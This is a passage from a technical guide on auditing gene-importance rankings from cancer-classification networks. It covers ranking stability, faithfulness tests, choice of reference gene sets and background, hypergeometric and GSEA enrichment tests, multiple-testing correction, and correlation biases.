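which is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical lists. Zuo and colleagues used it on networks that predict survival in 15 TCGA cancers from 2,000 genes. They trained 50 networks per cancer on different splits of the patients and compared the top 100 genes. In low-grade glioma, the median for DeepSHAP was just over 0.41, which corresponds to about 44 shared genes where chance would give five. Permutation importance, which shuffles one gene among the patients and measures how much accuracy falls, had a median of about 0.02 across the cancers, or roughly seven shared genes.

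Zuo and colleagues also found that more stable lists contained more genes associated with survival, and they suggest using stability as a proxy for biological validity. That suggestion goes too far, because a network that relies on how one hospital handles tissue could also produce the same list every time. The counts of survival genes are also hard to interpret. In low-grade glioma, a median of 96 of DeepSHAP's top 100 genes were associated with survival, but Shimoni found that 80% of random gene sets predicted survival in the same cancer.

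Other results suggest that rankings are far from random but still vary considerably between training runs. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measured how much a gene's percentile rank varied between runs on data about cells' response to interferon, an immune signal. The typical standard deviation was about 0.10 for integrated gradients, compared with 0.278 for unrelated rankings. In a list of 14,000 genes, 0.10 is 1,400 places. The top genes may vary less, but the auditor has to check whether they do.

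A ranking can also be stable across random seeds only because the seed has no effect on training. This happened in *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology* with XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another. Nothing in its training was random at the settings used, so every seed gave the same ranking. The ranking still changed when the researchers perturbed the data.

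Lists from different groups of patients may agree even less. *REDE* (2026) ranked genes by how much their expression differed between patient groups, without any neural network, in nine cohorts covering three cancers. Even the two cohorts that agreed most shared fewer than a third of their top 25 genes. The pancreatic cancer cohort used for discovery shared none with either of the other two.

### Correlated genes

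A ranking can change completely while the predictions stay the same. Suppose genes A and B always rise and fall together, and a network's score equals A. A network whose score equals B would make identical predictions for every patient, and so would one that uses half of each. The attributions would go entirely to A in the first network, entirely to B in the second, and half to each in the third. All three networks fit the data equally well, so the random starting weights or a technical setting determines which gene ranks first.

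Large groups of correlated genes have another problem. If a network spreads its reliance evenly over 20 interchangeable genes, each gets a twentieth of the credit, and a less important gene with no substitutes can outrank them all. Permutation importance does especially badly here, since the other 19 genes still carry the information when one is shuffled. Zuo and colleagues add that shuffling a single gene creates combinations of expression that no real tumour would have. (Correlation also distorts the p-values of overlap tests, which is a separate problem.)

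*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims in its subtitle that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In one of its experiments, the order of 23% of all feature pairs was unstable across 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds. When the test data varied too, the share was 37%.

One remedy is to rank groups of correlated genes. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for dependent features, compared top-30 lists from subsamples of the data, first by exact feature and then by correlated group. At the smallest sample size, grouping raised the Jaccard index for the MCIR method from 0.585 to 0.641 but lowered it for another method, PCIR, from 0.673 to 0.617. *MCIR* also warns that correlated features may not have the same function, so a biologist cannot tell from a stable group which gene to study.

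Another remedy is to average over many models. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, averaging about 25 models reduced the variation in attributions towards 1% on synthetic data. But a stable average may not describe any of the models averaged. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) demonstrated this on TCGA with 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguished tumours from normal tissue. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that adds up weighted gene values. Bensmail varied the regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and the split of the patients.

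Models with strong and weak regularisation differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of 100 splits under strong regularisation and in none under weak. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 splits under strong regularisation and 87 under weak. Bensmail then simulated analysts who average attributions over a range of settings and report the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports. The reported list shared 41 genes with the closest single model's list. Where the analyst centred the range mostly determined which model was closest.

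Bensmail got a worse result in a second test, which reconstructed a published biomarker workflow and refitted it on 20 resamples of its patients. The averaged list had 50 genes. The closest refit contained only 23 of them, and none appeared in all 20 refits. Bensmail's simulation averaged scores with their signs, so its figures may not hold for absolute values. However, choosing the genes that recurred most often did not avoid the losses either. An auditor who uses an averaged list should report the largest share of it found in any single model, which was 82% in the simulation and 46% in the reconstructed workflow.

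### Checking that the list is faithful

A stable list can still be wrong about which genes the network relies on. To test this, an auditor replaces the highest-ranked genes with their baseline values, a few at a time, and tracks the class score. If the ranking is right, the score should collapse after far fewer replacements than when the auditor picks genes at random. If the auditor starts with the lowest-ranked genes instead, the score should stay the same until many have been replaced. The auditor must not retrain the network during the test, because the list is supposed to describe the original one.

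Bontonou and colleagues summarised such curves with the prediction gap, which is the drop in the score averaged over the whole removal. If the score fell abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 after a fraction $q$ of the genes had been removed, the gap would be about $1-q$. The gap should therefore be close to 1 when the important genes are removed first and close to 0 when the unimportant ones are.

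The researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to sort TCGA tumours into 33 types from 16,335 genes. Balanced accuracy, which counts every cancer type equally, was 93.2% for the regression and 94.7% for the network. For the regression, the gap was about 0.95 when the important genes were removed first and 0.003 when the unimportant ones were. By the researchers' conversion to gene counts, the top 49 genes were enough to keep a prediction, but they weren't necessary, because a prediction broke only after about 817 top genes were removed. (The less rounded values in their table, 0.957 and 0.0035, give roughly 700 genes instead of 817 and 57 instead of 49.) By the same arithmetic, the neural network needed about 320 genes to keep a prediction and lost it after about 710 were removed.

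They also kept random genes and set all the others to their averages. Any 800 random genes were enough for good accuracy, even when none of them were among the genes identified as important for the cancer types. The regression therefore still predicted well after about 15,500 random genes were set to their averages, but its predictions failed when this was done to 817 top-ranked genes. This is decent evidence that integrated gradients found genes this model relies on, but not that those genes are special in the disease, since so many others carry the same information.

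The removal test sets hundreds of genes to their averages, which produces a sample unlike any real tumour, so the output may change just because the input is strange. Removing the same number of random genes for comparison reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The test also doesn't show whether training shaped the list, which requires a comparison with untrained networks.

Nobody knows the true list of genes for a real cancer, so Bontonou and colleagues also simulated data with a known list. Each of 33 artificial cancer types had 37 overactive pathways among 15,000 genes. When the types had separate pathways, the regression classified 99.5% of samples correctly, and 72% of its top genes belonged to the right pathways. When pathways could overlap, as they do in real cells, accuracy rose to 99.9% but the share of correct genes fell to 43%. Spreading each gene's attribution over the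 genes correlated with it raised that share to 96%. This improvement may not carry over to real tumours, because the simulation made genes in the same pathway strongly correlated. Bontonou and colleagues conclude that ranking genes by importance is not enough to identify biomarkers robustly.

### Comparing network rankings with statistical ones

The 2024 comparison covered five tasks using data from TCGA and two related collections. Bontonou and colleagues trained XGBoost, two versions of logistic regression, a standard neural network and a graph neural network, which uses links between correlated genes. They ranked genes for the networks and regressions with integrated gradients, and compared these rankings with statistical ones made without a classifier. Two of the statistical rankings came from DESeq2 and EdgeR, standard tools for finding genes whose expression differs between groups.

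The networks had no clear advantage in accuracy. All five models distinguished breast tumours from healthy tissue with a balanced accuracy between 98.3% and 99.7%. In sorting tumours into the PAM50 subtypes, the logistic regression that uses few genes reached 92.3%, while the two networks reached about 87%.

In the easier task, telling breast tumours from healthy tissue, models retrained on only their ten top-ranked genes did as well as with all 14,373, except the graph network, which needed 100. But the 100 lowest-ranked genes also gave the best possible accuracy. About 90% of all genes differed significantly between tumours and healthy tissue, so almost any selection would have worked. For the subtypes, the 500 top-ranked genes were enough, but the lowest-ranked genes did only slightly worse, and random genes fell in between.

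These retraining results describe the information in the data. To see what the trained models used, the researchers masked the lowest-ranked genes without retraining. The regression that uses few genes needed about 70 genes to keep its prediction for a breast tumour. The standard network needed about 1,400 and the graph network about 2,700, so a list of the top 100 genes covers only a small part of what either network uses.

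The top-ranked genes varied between methods, most of all between the statistical tools and the trained models. Even for a single logistic regression, ranking by weight and ranking by integrated gradients gave different genes. When the graph network was trained to tell many cancers from healthy tissue, its top 100 genes differed between the two classes no more than random genes did. The researchers think this casts serious doubt on that network's explanations. The standard network performed better when retrained on genes chosen by DESeq2 than on its own top genes. They suggest that this network reaches nearly perfect accuracy so quickly in training that it never needs the genes with the largest differences.

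They conclude that top-ranked genes can serve as biomarkers for a particular cancer, but that such lists may be too incomplete to explain its biology. The different lists also led to different pathways, with limited agreement between methods. Bensmail's results on TCGA are consistent with this.

### The survey and audit by Zhou, Huang and Li

Few published studies make either check. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 genomics papers published between 2010 and 2025, using a language model to extract their practices. They found that 86% used only one explanation method, and nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the output made sense. Most presented one to three successes, typically without reporting how many other cases the researchers had examined. Only 2.81%, about 100 papers, tested an explanation in the laboratory.

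An author checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the language model 98% of the time overall, but only 96% on the type of validation. That 4% error rate is larger than the 2.81% figure, so the figure is only approximate, though the general conclusion would hold even if the error rate were much higher.

Their paper also includes an audit that uses models of DNA sequence rather than cancer classifiers. The models predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off, binds to a stretch of DNA. This task is well suited to testing explanations because a public database, UniBind, lists where the proteins actually bind. The audit covered five transcription factors, three models and five explanation methods, including integrated gradients.

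The methods disagreed strongly. The average rank correlation between any two of them was below 0.4, and for one pair it was slightly negative. The closest pair, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (which DeepSHAP builds on), had a Jaccard index of 0.494 for the top 20 positions. This means they shared about 13 of their top 20, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as agreement on fewer than half.

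For each sequence, they then took the stretch with the highest attributions and measured how much of it overlapped the true binding site. They report these results for the most accurate model:

| Transcription factor | Model's accuracy | Overlap with the true site |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 95% | median above 0.5 |
| GATA1 | 94% | median mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| MAX | 89% | median 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 87% | close to zero in most sequences |
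| TBP | 85% | close to zero in most sequences |

MAX was chosen as an easy case on which any valid method should succeed. SP1 and TBP were chosen as hard cases because they bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, and a model can predict binding from that mix without locating the site.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures on SP1 and TBP to this background composition. The audit can't show whether the explanations or the models are at fault. If a model does use the overall mix of letters, an explanation that ignores the binding site is accurate, and the model has learned a shortcut. The faithfulness test doesn't resolve this, because the models for SP1 and TBP went on predicting binding with most of the sequence masked, whichever method set the masking order. The evidence may be spread over the whole sequence, or the models may respond oddly to masked DNA.

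The paper proposes seven guidelines in three tiers, according to the effort they take:

- The minimum for every study is to use at least three explanation methods of different kinds and report how well they agree, to compare them with random scores, to fix numerical criteria before looking at the explanations, and to report results for all test samples instead of selected examples.
- With more computing, researchers should test faithfulness against random masking and repeat the evaluation under different conditions, such as for confident and uncertain predictions.
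- In the laboratory, they should choose targets at random from the whole range of scores, register them in advance, include controls and publish the failures.

One of the guidelines is to stop if the methods disagree strongly or do little better than random. Most of the guidelines carry over to cancer classifiers, but this one seems too strict. In the paper's own audit, the methods were poorly correlated for every protein, even CTCF, whose binding site all five located reasonably well. Disagreement is a good reason to run a faithfulness test to see which method describes the network best. Agreement is weak evidence when the methods are closely related, like integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

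### Fixing the cut-off in advance

The last choice is how many genes to put on the top list. An analyst who tests the top 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 against a set of cancer genes has six chances to get a significant result. If the six tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance 26% of the time. The true figure is lower because each longer list contains the shorter ones, but reporting only the smallest p-value is still misleading.

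Zuo and colleagues compared cut-offs from 20 to 300 and chose 100, partly because it captured the main survival signal. They used it for all six methods, so it was a reasonable choice for comparing them. But choosing a cut-off by how many known genes it captures would be circular in a test of whether one network's genes match known biology.

An auditor can base the cut-off on the stability and faithfulness checks, which don't use the reference set. For example, the list could end at the length where its chance-corrected stability is highest, or where the genes left out no longer affect the output. Before opening the reference set, the auditor should record this length, the attribution method, the baseline and whether the scores are absolute, because each can change which genes make the list.

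## Testing the overlap with known cancer genes

After fixing the top list, the auditor tests its overlap with a reference set. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on the choice of reference set and background.

### What the reference sets contain

The Cancer Gene Census is part of COSMIC, a database of cancer mutations at the Sanger Institute in England. Curators compile it from the literature. According to the Sanger Institute's *Cancer Gene Census*, at least two independent groups must have reported clear mutation patterns in specified cancers for a gene to be included, and statistical analyses of broad genomic data do not count as evidence. Two scientists must also find the evidence convincing. The resulting list is short and conservative. It had 719 genes when *The COSMIC Cancer Gene Census* (Sondka, Bamford and colleagues, 2018) described it after a complete re-evaluation.

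COSMIC's *Cancer Gene Census, Hallmarks and the new tier system* divides the Census into two tiers. Tier 1 requires both documented activity that may drive cancer and evidence that changes to the gene's protein promote the disease. Tier 2 genes have strong indications of a role in cancer but less evidence.

IntOGen, from the research institute IRB Barcelona, uses the kind of statistics that the Census leaves out. Its software models how many mutations each gene would collect if none of them helped the tumour, then looks for genes with more mutations than this or with mutations in unexpected places. Martinez Jimenez (2020) applied this approach to 28,076 tumours of 66 types and produced a list of 568 genes, according to ecancer's *568 genes identified with the potential to trigger cancer*. Statistical searches also produce false hits, so the filters in IntOGen's *Drivers postprocessing* discard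 genes that are barely active in the tumour type and some genes that vary so much between people that sequencing errors are likely.

Because the two lists rest on different evidence, some researchers combine them. Sanger DepMap's *Gene Mapping & Cancer Driver Annotation* counts a gene as a driver if it is in either IntOGen or Tier 1 of the Census. The choice of list matters even for well-established drivers. Three standard sources together contain 591 of them after likely false positives are removed, but only 11% of these are in all three.

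OncoKB, maintained by Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, mainly records what individual mutations do and which drugs may work against them. Its list of cancer genes has more than 1,000 entries, partly because it includes genes from clinical sequencing panels. A gene may therefore be on the list only because laboratories thought it was worth testing.

The 50 Hallmark sets in MSigDB, a database of 35,361 human gene sets, each represent a biological process or state, such as inflammation. A computer procedure built them from overlaps between other sets in the database, keeping genes whose expression rises and falls together. Despite the name, they are not lists of cancer genes, and they are not the hallmark sets used by HallmarkGraph.

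In *Clarification on Hallmark Gene Set Gene Counts*, Joy E (2025) counted 7,322 entries but only 4,384 different genes in the 2025 release of the 50 Hallmark sets, and a member of the software's support team confirmed these counts. That is over a fifth of all protein-coding genes, so ten random genes would include at least one Hallmark gene about 92% of the time. An auditor should therefore test each set separately instead of checking whether the top genes appear in any of them. The counts change slightly with each release, so the auditor should record the version.

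### Matching the reference set to the task

A driver list is the wrong reference for some good classifiers. In 2020, researchers in the Pan-Cancer Analysis of Whole Genomes, an international sequencing project, trained a network to identify 24 tumour types from mutations. They divided the genome into about 3,000 stretches of a million DNA letters each, and gave the network the share of a tumour's mutations in each stretch and the mix of mutation types, such as the changes that sunlight causes. In nearly every tumour, at least 99% of the single-letter mutations were passengers.

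The network correctly classified 91% of held-out tumours, 88% of primary tumours from other projects and 83% of metastases. Accuracy fell slightly when the researchers added about 2,000 features describing driver genes and their pathways, and fell greatly when they used driver features alone.

Passengers are informative because mutations collect at different rates in open and tightly packed DNA, and the packing depends on the type of cell the tumour grew from. The network was therefore using real biology to identify the tissue of origin. But its top-ranked features would be stretches of DNA, and there is no reason to expect them to contain many drivers. The network could therefore fail a driver-gene test even though it identifies the tissue well. It would be better to compare its top-ranked features with a map of how DNA is packed in each tissue.

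Such a test would also not have revealed the network's clearest weakness, whether the network passed or failed. In the data from other projects, the network misclassified 13% of liver tumours as medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. The researchers suspect this happened because these liver samples had a median of 3,202 mutations, compared with 22,230 in the liver tumours used for training.

The reference has to match the claim about the classifier. If the claim is that a network recognises tissue from gene expression, the reference should be genes specific to each tissue, such as albumin for the liver. If the claim is that a network has found the mutations that drive the disease, the Cancer Gene Census and IntOGen are suitable. Hallmark sets suit claims about processes, such as an immune response. The auditor should fix the reference, like the cut-off, before comparing it with the top list.

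### The hypergeometric test

Suppose the background has ten genes, three of which are cancer genes, and the network's top list of three includes two of them. There are $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ possible top lists. There are three ways to choose two of the three cancer genes and seven ways to choose the remaining gene, so 21 lists have exactly two cancer genes. One more list has all three. The chance that a random list does at least as well as the network's is therefore 22/120, or about 0.18.

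The general formula counts lists in the same way. If the background has $N$ genes, $K$ of which are in the reference set, and the top list has $n$ genes, $x$ of which are in the reference set, then

$$p = \sum_{i=x}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the list contains exactly $i$ reference genes, and the sum is the probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one. This is the hypergeometric test. Its null hypothesis is that every list of $n$ background genes is equally likely, in which case the expected number of reference genes is $nK/N$.

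Fisher's exact test starts from a table that sorts the background genes by whether they are in the top list and whether they are in the reference set. It keeps the row and column totals fixed and calculates the probability of each possible table using the hypergeometric formula. The one-sided Fisher's test for enrichment is therefore the same as the hypergeometric test.

The two-sided version also counts tables with surprisingly few reference genes, so its p-value is usually larger. Some common statistics software uses this version by default. If a paper gives only a p-value from "Fisher's exact test", readers can't tell which version the researchers used.

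### Choosing the background

Suppose a network's top list has 200 genes, 15 of which are cancer genes. The developers gave the network 5,000 genes, but an analyst could also compare the list with all 20,000 protein-coding genes. The result changes completely:

| | Whole genome | Genes the network received |
|---|---|---|
| Genes in the background | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Cancer genes among them | 700 (3.5%) | 350 (7%) |
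| Cancer genes expected in the top 200 | 7 | 14 |
| Cancer genes found in the top 200 | 15 | 15 |
| p-value | 0.0047 | 0.43 |

The second column is the correct one. The developers' choice of genes had already doubled the share of cancer genes before training, and the network added almost nothing. The small p-value with the whole genome as background reflects that choice.

With this mistake, even a network that ranked its genes at random would usually pass the test. Against the whole genome, 12 cancer genes in the top 200 are enough for a p-value below 0.05, but 200 genes drawn at random from the 5,000 would include at least 12 cancer genes about 75% of the time.

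*HallmarkGraph* is an extreme case. Its data covered 44,793 genes, but the network received only the 6,448 that belonged to gene sets for ten cancer hallmarks. If an analyst counted the hallmark genes in its top 200 and used all 44,793 genes as the background, the expected number would be 29 and the observed number would always be 200. The p-value would be tiny even if the network had never been trained. The right background is the 6,448 genes the network received. Since all of them are hallmark genes, the p-value would be 1 for any list. The analyst could still test whether one hallmark is over-represented relative to the others.

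If a classifier is built on a clinical sequencing panel that contains only cancer genes, a list of its top-ranked genes cannot be enriched for cancer genes in general. The auditor then needs a narrower reference list, such as the driver genes of one tumour type.

The background should contain every gene that remained after all filtering before training and could have received an attribution. The auditor also has to remove reference genes that are not in the background. In the example, the 350 cancer genes that the network never received could not have entered its top list, so leaving them in $K$ would make the expected count too high. Even with the right background, some genes are more likely than others to enter a top list for reasons unrelated to cancer, and those biases need separate corrections.

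### Correcting for many tests

An auditor who tests each of the 50 Hallmark sets in 33 tumour types runs 1,650 tests. If nothing is enriched, about 82 of them will still have p-values below 0.05, an average of two or three apparently significant pathways per tumour type.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it would require a p-value below 0.05/1,650, or 0.00003. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it may miss many enriched pathways.

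Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less strict method in 1995, which controls the false discovery rate instead. With $m$ tests and a target rate $\alpha$, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and declares the first $k$ results significant. The reasoning is that if the auditor accepts every p-value up to some threshold $t$, chance will supply at most about $mt$ of the accepted results. If $k$ results pass, the share that are false should be no more than about $mt/k$.

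For example, suppose 100 of the 1,650 p-values are 0.003 or lower. Chance would produce about five that low on average, so the estimated share of false positives is 5% and the auditor can accept all 100. If instead 100 p-values were below 0.05 but none were very small, chance could account for 82 of them.

Many papers report an adjusted p-value, often called $q$, which is the lowest false discovery rate at which the result would count as significant. It is roughly the p-value multiplied by $m$ and divided by its rank. The p-value of 0.0047 from the earlier example would be convincing for a single planned test, but 1,650 tests would produce about eight p-values that low by chance. If it were the tenth smallest, its adjusted value would be about 0.78, but if it were the 200th smallest, it would be about 0.039.

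The correction has to include every test the auditor ran. Correcting for the 50 pathways separately within each tumour type does not support a claim about the whole collection. If nothing were enriched and the tumour types were independent, at least one type would still have a significant pathway about 82% of the time.

The tests in this example are not independent, because Hallmark sets share genes and the lists for different tumour types come from the same network. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the method still works under certain kinds of positive correlation. They also gave a stricter version that works under any correlation, which would divide the thresholds here by about eight.

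### Driver mutations in TMO-Net+

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMO-Net+*, used the hypergeometric test on a network that combines gene expression, mutations, copy number (how many copies of each stretch of DNA a tumour has) and methylation (a chemical modification of DNA). They trained it on 8,217 TCGA samples of 32 cancer types. They calculated integrated gradients for 300 samples, averaged the absolute values, and tested the top 200 genes from the mutation data and the top 200 from the expression data for overlap with a strict list of drivers.

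Of the top 200 mutation genes, 42 were drivers, compared with 4.9 expected by chance (adjusted p = 3.41 × 10⁻²⁹). This excess is too large to attribute to chance. The expected number matches the right background, the 4,539 mutation genes that the network received, if 111 of them were drivers (200 × 111/4,539 = 4.9).

The overlap could still be explained by mutation frequency. Drivers tend to be mutated often, so a ranking that favours commonly mutated genes will favour drivers too. None of the top 200 mutation genes came from the least frequently mutated quarter of the genes, where a random list would have had about 50. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by neutralising the mutation data for the 111 drivers in 1,200 samples and measuring how far the score for the correct cancer type fell. They repeated this with 1,000 sets of other genes, matched for how often they are mutated. The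 score fell by 0.0595 for the drivers and by about 0.01 on average for the matched sets. No matched set had as large an effect as the drivers, which gives a p-value of 0.001.

This is good evidence that the network uses driver mutations more than their frequency alone would explain, but they seem to play only a small part in its predictions. The average score for the correct type was about 3.7 in a similar group of samples, so neutralising all 111 drivers lowered it by less than 2%. This average covers all tumours, so the effect may be much larger in those that have a particular driver mutation.

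The network relies more on gene expression than on the type of data that gave the impressive result. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the expression values among the genes within each sample, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.2%. Shuffling any of the other three data types had a smaller effect. Yet only two of the top 200 expression genes were drivers, about as many as expected by chance (adjusted p = 0.618).

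Drivers are defined by their mutations, and a gene can drive a cancer without its expression indicating the type of cancer. The expression result therefore doesn't mean that the network failed to learn biology. Testing that list against tissue-specific genes would be more informative.

### Comparing two models instead of the background

A second example from 2026 compares the lists of top-ranked features from two models. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing cancer classification accuracy with a self-attention network using panel capture sequencing*, trained a network called Conv1D to distinguish eight cancer types using the number of variants in each gene. It classified about 90% of samples correctly. They trained it 1,000 times, recorded the 1,000 features with the highest attention weights in each run, and selected the features that recurred more often than expected by chance.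 Attention weights, which a network computes to combine its inputs, are a questionable measure of importance, and Liu and colleagues deliberately avoided using them as one.

Of the 4,329 genes selected for Conv1D, 155 (3.6%) were drivers according to the September 2024 version of IntOGen. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the count was 90 of 2,666 (3.4%). Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.35, which is consistent with a one-sided test. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is not significant but still claim that Conv1D outperforms traditional models in "functional relevance", which this comparison does not support.

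Comparing the two models' shares also doesn't show whether either model found more drivers than chance would, because the shares can be similar whether both models are good at finding drivers or neither is. An auditor has to compare each model's list with the share of drivers among all the features, which is unclear here. The data had 44,607 features. If IntOGen's 2024 list was about as long as its 2020 list of 568 genes, and all of those genes were among the features, random lists of the same sizes as the models' lists would contain about 55 and 34 drivers. Both models would then have nearly three times as many drivers as expected by chance.

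But 44,607 is more than twice the number of protein-coding genes, so many of the features can't be on a list of driver genes. If all the selected genes were protein-coding, the expected numbers against a background of 20,000 would be 123 and 76, and the excess would shrink to 26% for Conv1D and 19% for the random forest. It could disappear if the models mostly selected from genes on a sequencing panel, because panels concentrate on genes already linked to cancer. Several of the study's cancer types included samples sequenced with such a panel.

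The selection threshold is another weakness. Jia and colleagues describe the genes in this comparison as having a selection p-value of 0.05 or less. If they didn't correct for multiple testing at this step, up to 2,230 of the 44,607 features could pass by chance. That is more than half the number they selected for Conv1D and most of the number they selected for the random forest. Chance selections would move the share of driver genes in each model's selection closer to the background share, making the two models look more alike.

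The variant counts also look wrong. For JHY, one of the genes the paper highlights, the median count per sample was between 120 and 160, depending on the cancer type. At the mutation rate of the liver tumours in the whole-genome data, about one per 135,000 letters, a gene would have to be 16 million letters long to have 120 mutations, several times longer than any human gene. A likely cause is the software that Jia and colleagues used to fill in variants missing from the sequencing. If so, Conv1D may be learning partly from differences in data processing, and counting driver genes would not reveal this.

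### Using the whole ranking

The overlap test treats the gene ranked 200th as fully important and the gene ranked 201st as irrelevant. Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), which Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues introduced in 2005, avoids the cut-off by using the whole ranking. The analysis goes down the ranking from the top and keeps a running total. If $r_i$ is the score of gene $i$, and the gene is in the reference set $S$, the total rises by

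$$\frac{|r_i|}{\sum_{j\in S}|r_j|}.$$

If the gene is not in the set, the total falls by $1/(N-K)$. The total starts and ends at zero, and the enrichment score is its value where it is furthest from zero. A high positive score means the reference genes are concentrated near the top of the ranking.

In the ten-gene example, suppose the three cancer genes rank first, third and fourth. If each counts equally, the running total rises by 1/3 at a cancer gene and falls by 1/7 at any other. It starts at 0.33, drops to 0.19, rises to 0.52 and peaks at 0.86 before falling back to zero, so the enrichment score is 0.86. Of the 120 ways to place three genes among ten ranks, four give a score at least that high, so the p-value is 4/120, or 0.033. The overlap test gives a p-value of 0.18 with a cut-off of three genes and 0.033 with a cut-off of four. GSEA does not require choosing a cut-off. It uses the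 most favourable point in the ranking, but it does the same for every random arrangement, so the p-value already accounts for the search.

GSEA is preferable when a network relies on many genes rather than a few, as the neural networks in Bontonou and colleagues' comparison did. Suppose the 100 genes of a pathway all rank between 500th and 3,000th out of 14,000. None of them would be in the top 200, so the overlap test would miss the pathway. The GSEA enrichment score, with equal steps for each pathway gene, would be at least 0.79, far higher than randomly placed genes would produce.

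The overlap test is better for a classifier that relies on few features. If a regression uses only 70 genes, the order of the other thousands is mostly noise, so analysing it adds little. The overlap test is also the natural choice when a laboratory plans to study a fixed number of top genes.

GSEA was designed for rankings that run from strongly positive to strongly negative, where both ends matter. When genes are ranked by absolute attribution, the bottom of the ranking holds the genes the network uses little or not at all, so only a positive enrichment score is evidence that it uses a pathway. To get the p-value, the auditor can shuffle either the gene names or the patients' labels. Shuffling the gene names is fast, but it treats genes as independent, which can make the p-value far too small when the expression of a pathway's genes is correlated. Shuffling the patients' labels preserves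 those correlations, but the auditor then has to retrain the network and recompute the attributions after every shuffle.

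## Biases that make an overlap look significant

Wijesooriya and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, screened 186 research articles and found that 95% of the overlap analyses used an unsuitable background or did not describe one, and 43% did not correct for multiple tests. An auditor who avoids both mistakes can still get a tiny p-value from a network that has learned nothing about the reference genes. This can happen because genes are correlated, because some are easier to measure or better studied than others, or because the reference set influenced the analysis before the test.

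### Genes that rise and fall together

The hypergeometric test assumes that every list of background genes is equally likely. In tumours, the expression levels of genes in a pathway tend to rise and fall together, so a network that ranks one of these genes highly will often rank the others highly too.

Suppose 10,000 genes form 500 blocks of 20, and within each patient all the genes in a block have the same value. A network picks ten blocks at random and relies equally on every gene in them, so its top list contains 200 genes. If a pathway consists of one block, the list has a 2% chance of containing all of it. The hypergeometric test gives this event a p-value below 10⁻³⁴ because it treats the 20 genes as if they had been picked separately, when they were picked together as a block.

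Real correlations are much weaker, but they still matter. Suppose each of a pathway's $m$ genes has a score with a variance of 1, and the average correlation between two of these scores is $r$. The variance of the pathway's mean score is then

$$\frac{m + m(m-1)r}{m^2} = \frac{1+(m-1)r}{m}.$$

If the scores of $m$ genes are independent and each has variance 1, their mean has variance $1/m$. An average correlation of $r$ between the scores multiplies this variance by $1+(m-1)r$, the variance inflation factor. For 50 genes with an average correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. A z-score that ignores the correlation is then too large by a factor of 1.86, the square root of 3.45, so a z-score of 3.1 should be about 1.7. The one-sided p-value rises from 0.001 to almost 0.05.

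In *Camera*, Wu and Smyth (2012) simulated 10,000 genes, none of which differed between two groups of four samples. The 100 genes in the tested set had a correlation of 0.05 with each other, and all the others were uncorrelated. Four existing tests, each meant to have a false positive rate of 5%, had rates of 37% to 42%. The inflation factor of 5.95 predicts a rate of 42%.

Their own method, CAMERA, estimates the correlation from the data and corrects for it. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives the statistic, which in the notation used here is

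$$T = \frac{\delta}{s\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(m-1)r}{m}+\dfrac{1}{N-m}}},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the mean scores inside and outside the set, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the scores and $N$ is the number of genes in the background. In the simulation, CAMERA gave false positives just under 5% of the time. It also lost little power. When the genes were in fact independent and all of them differed slightly between the groups, it detected the difference 70% of the time, compared with 72% for an uncorrected test.

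Genes in the same set are usually correlated. In 94 breast tumours, Wu and Smyth found a positive average correlation in 96% of the MSigDB sets they examined, although the average for all genes was only 0.0026. Even in sorted cells from genetically identical mice, almost half of the sets had an inflation factor significantly above 1. Bioconductor's *gene set correlations*, a set of lecture notes, suggests three causes, with differences between laboratory batches as the most important, followed by amplifications (stretches of DNA that a tumour has copied many times) and the networks through which genes regulate each other.

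An auditor can check for the problem by subtracting each class's mean expression, so that differences between classes don't count as correlation, and then calculating each set's inflation factor. Large sets need the most care because even a small average correlation can give them a large inflation factor. One set of 580 genes that are more active in the basal-like subtype of breast cancer had an average correlation of only 0.039, but its inflation factor was 23.6, which would make an uncorrected z-score almost five times too large. A strong signal can still survive the correction, as it did when Wu and Smyth compared basal-like tumours with other subtypes and the set's corrected p-value was about 10⁻⁹.

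### Competitive and self-contained null hypotheses

Shuffling the patients' labels also preserves the correlations, but it tests a different claim. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007) distinguished two null hypotheses. The self-contained null is that no gene in the set is associated with the label, and the competitive null is that the genes in the set are no more associated with it than other genes are. For a network, the first becomes "the network does not use this pathway" and the second becomes "the network uses this pathway no more than it uses other genes".

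The overlap test is a competitive test. According to *A Biological Evaluation of Six Gene Set Analysis Methods*, Goeman and Bühlmann warned that competitive tests based on drawing random genes are prone to serious errors because they assume genes are independent. The evaluation therefore concentrated on self-contained tests, which shuffle patients.

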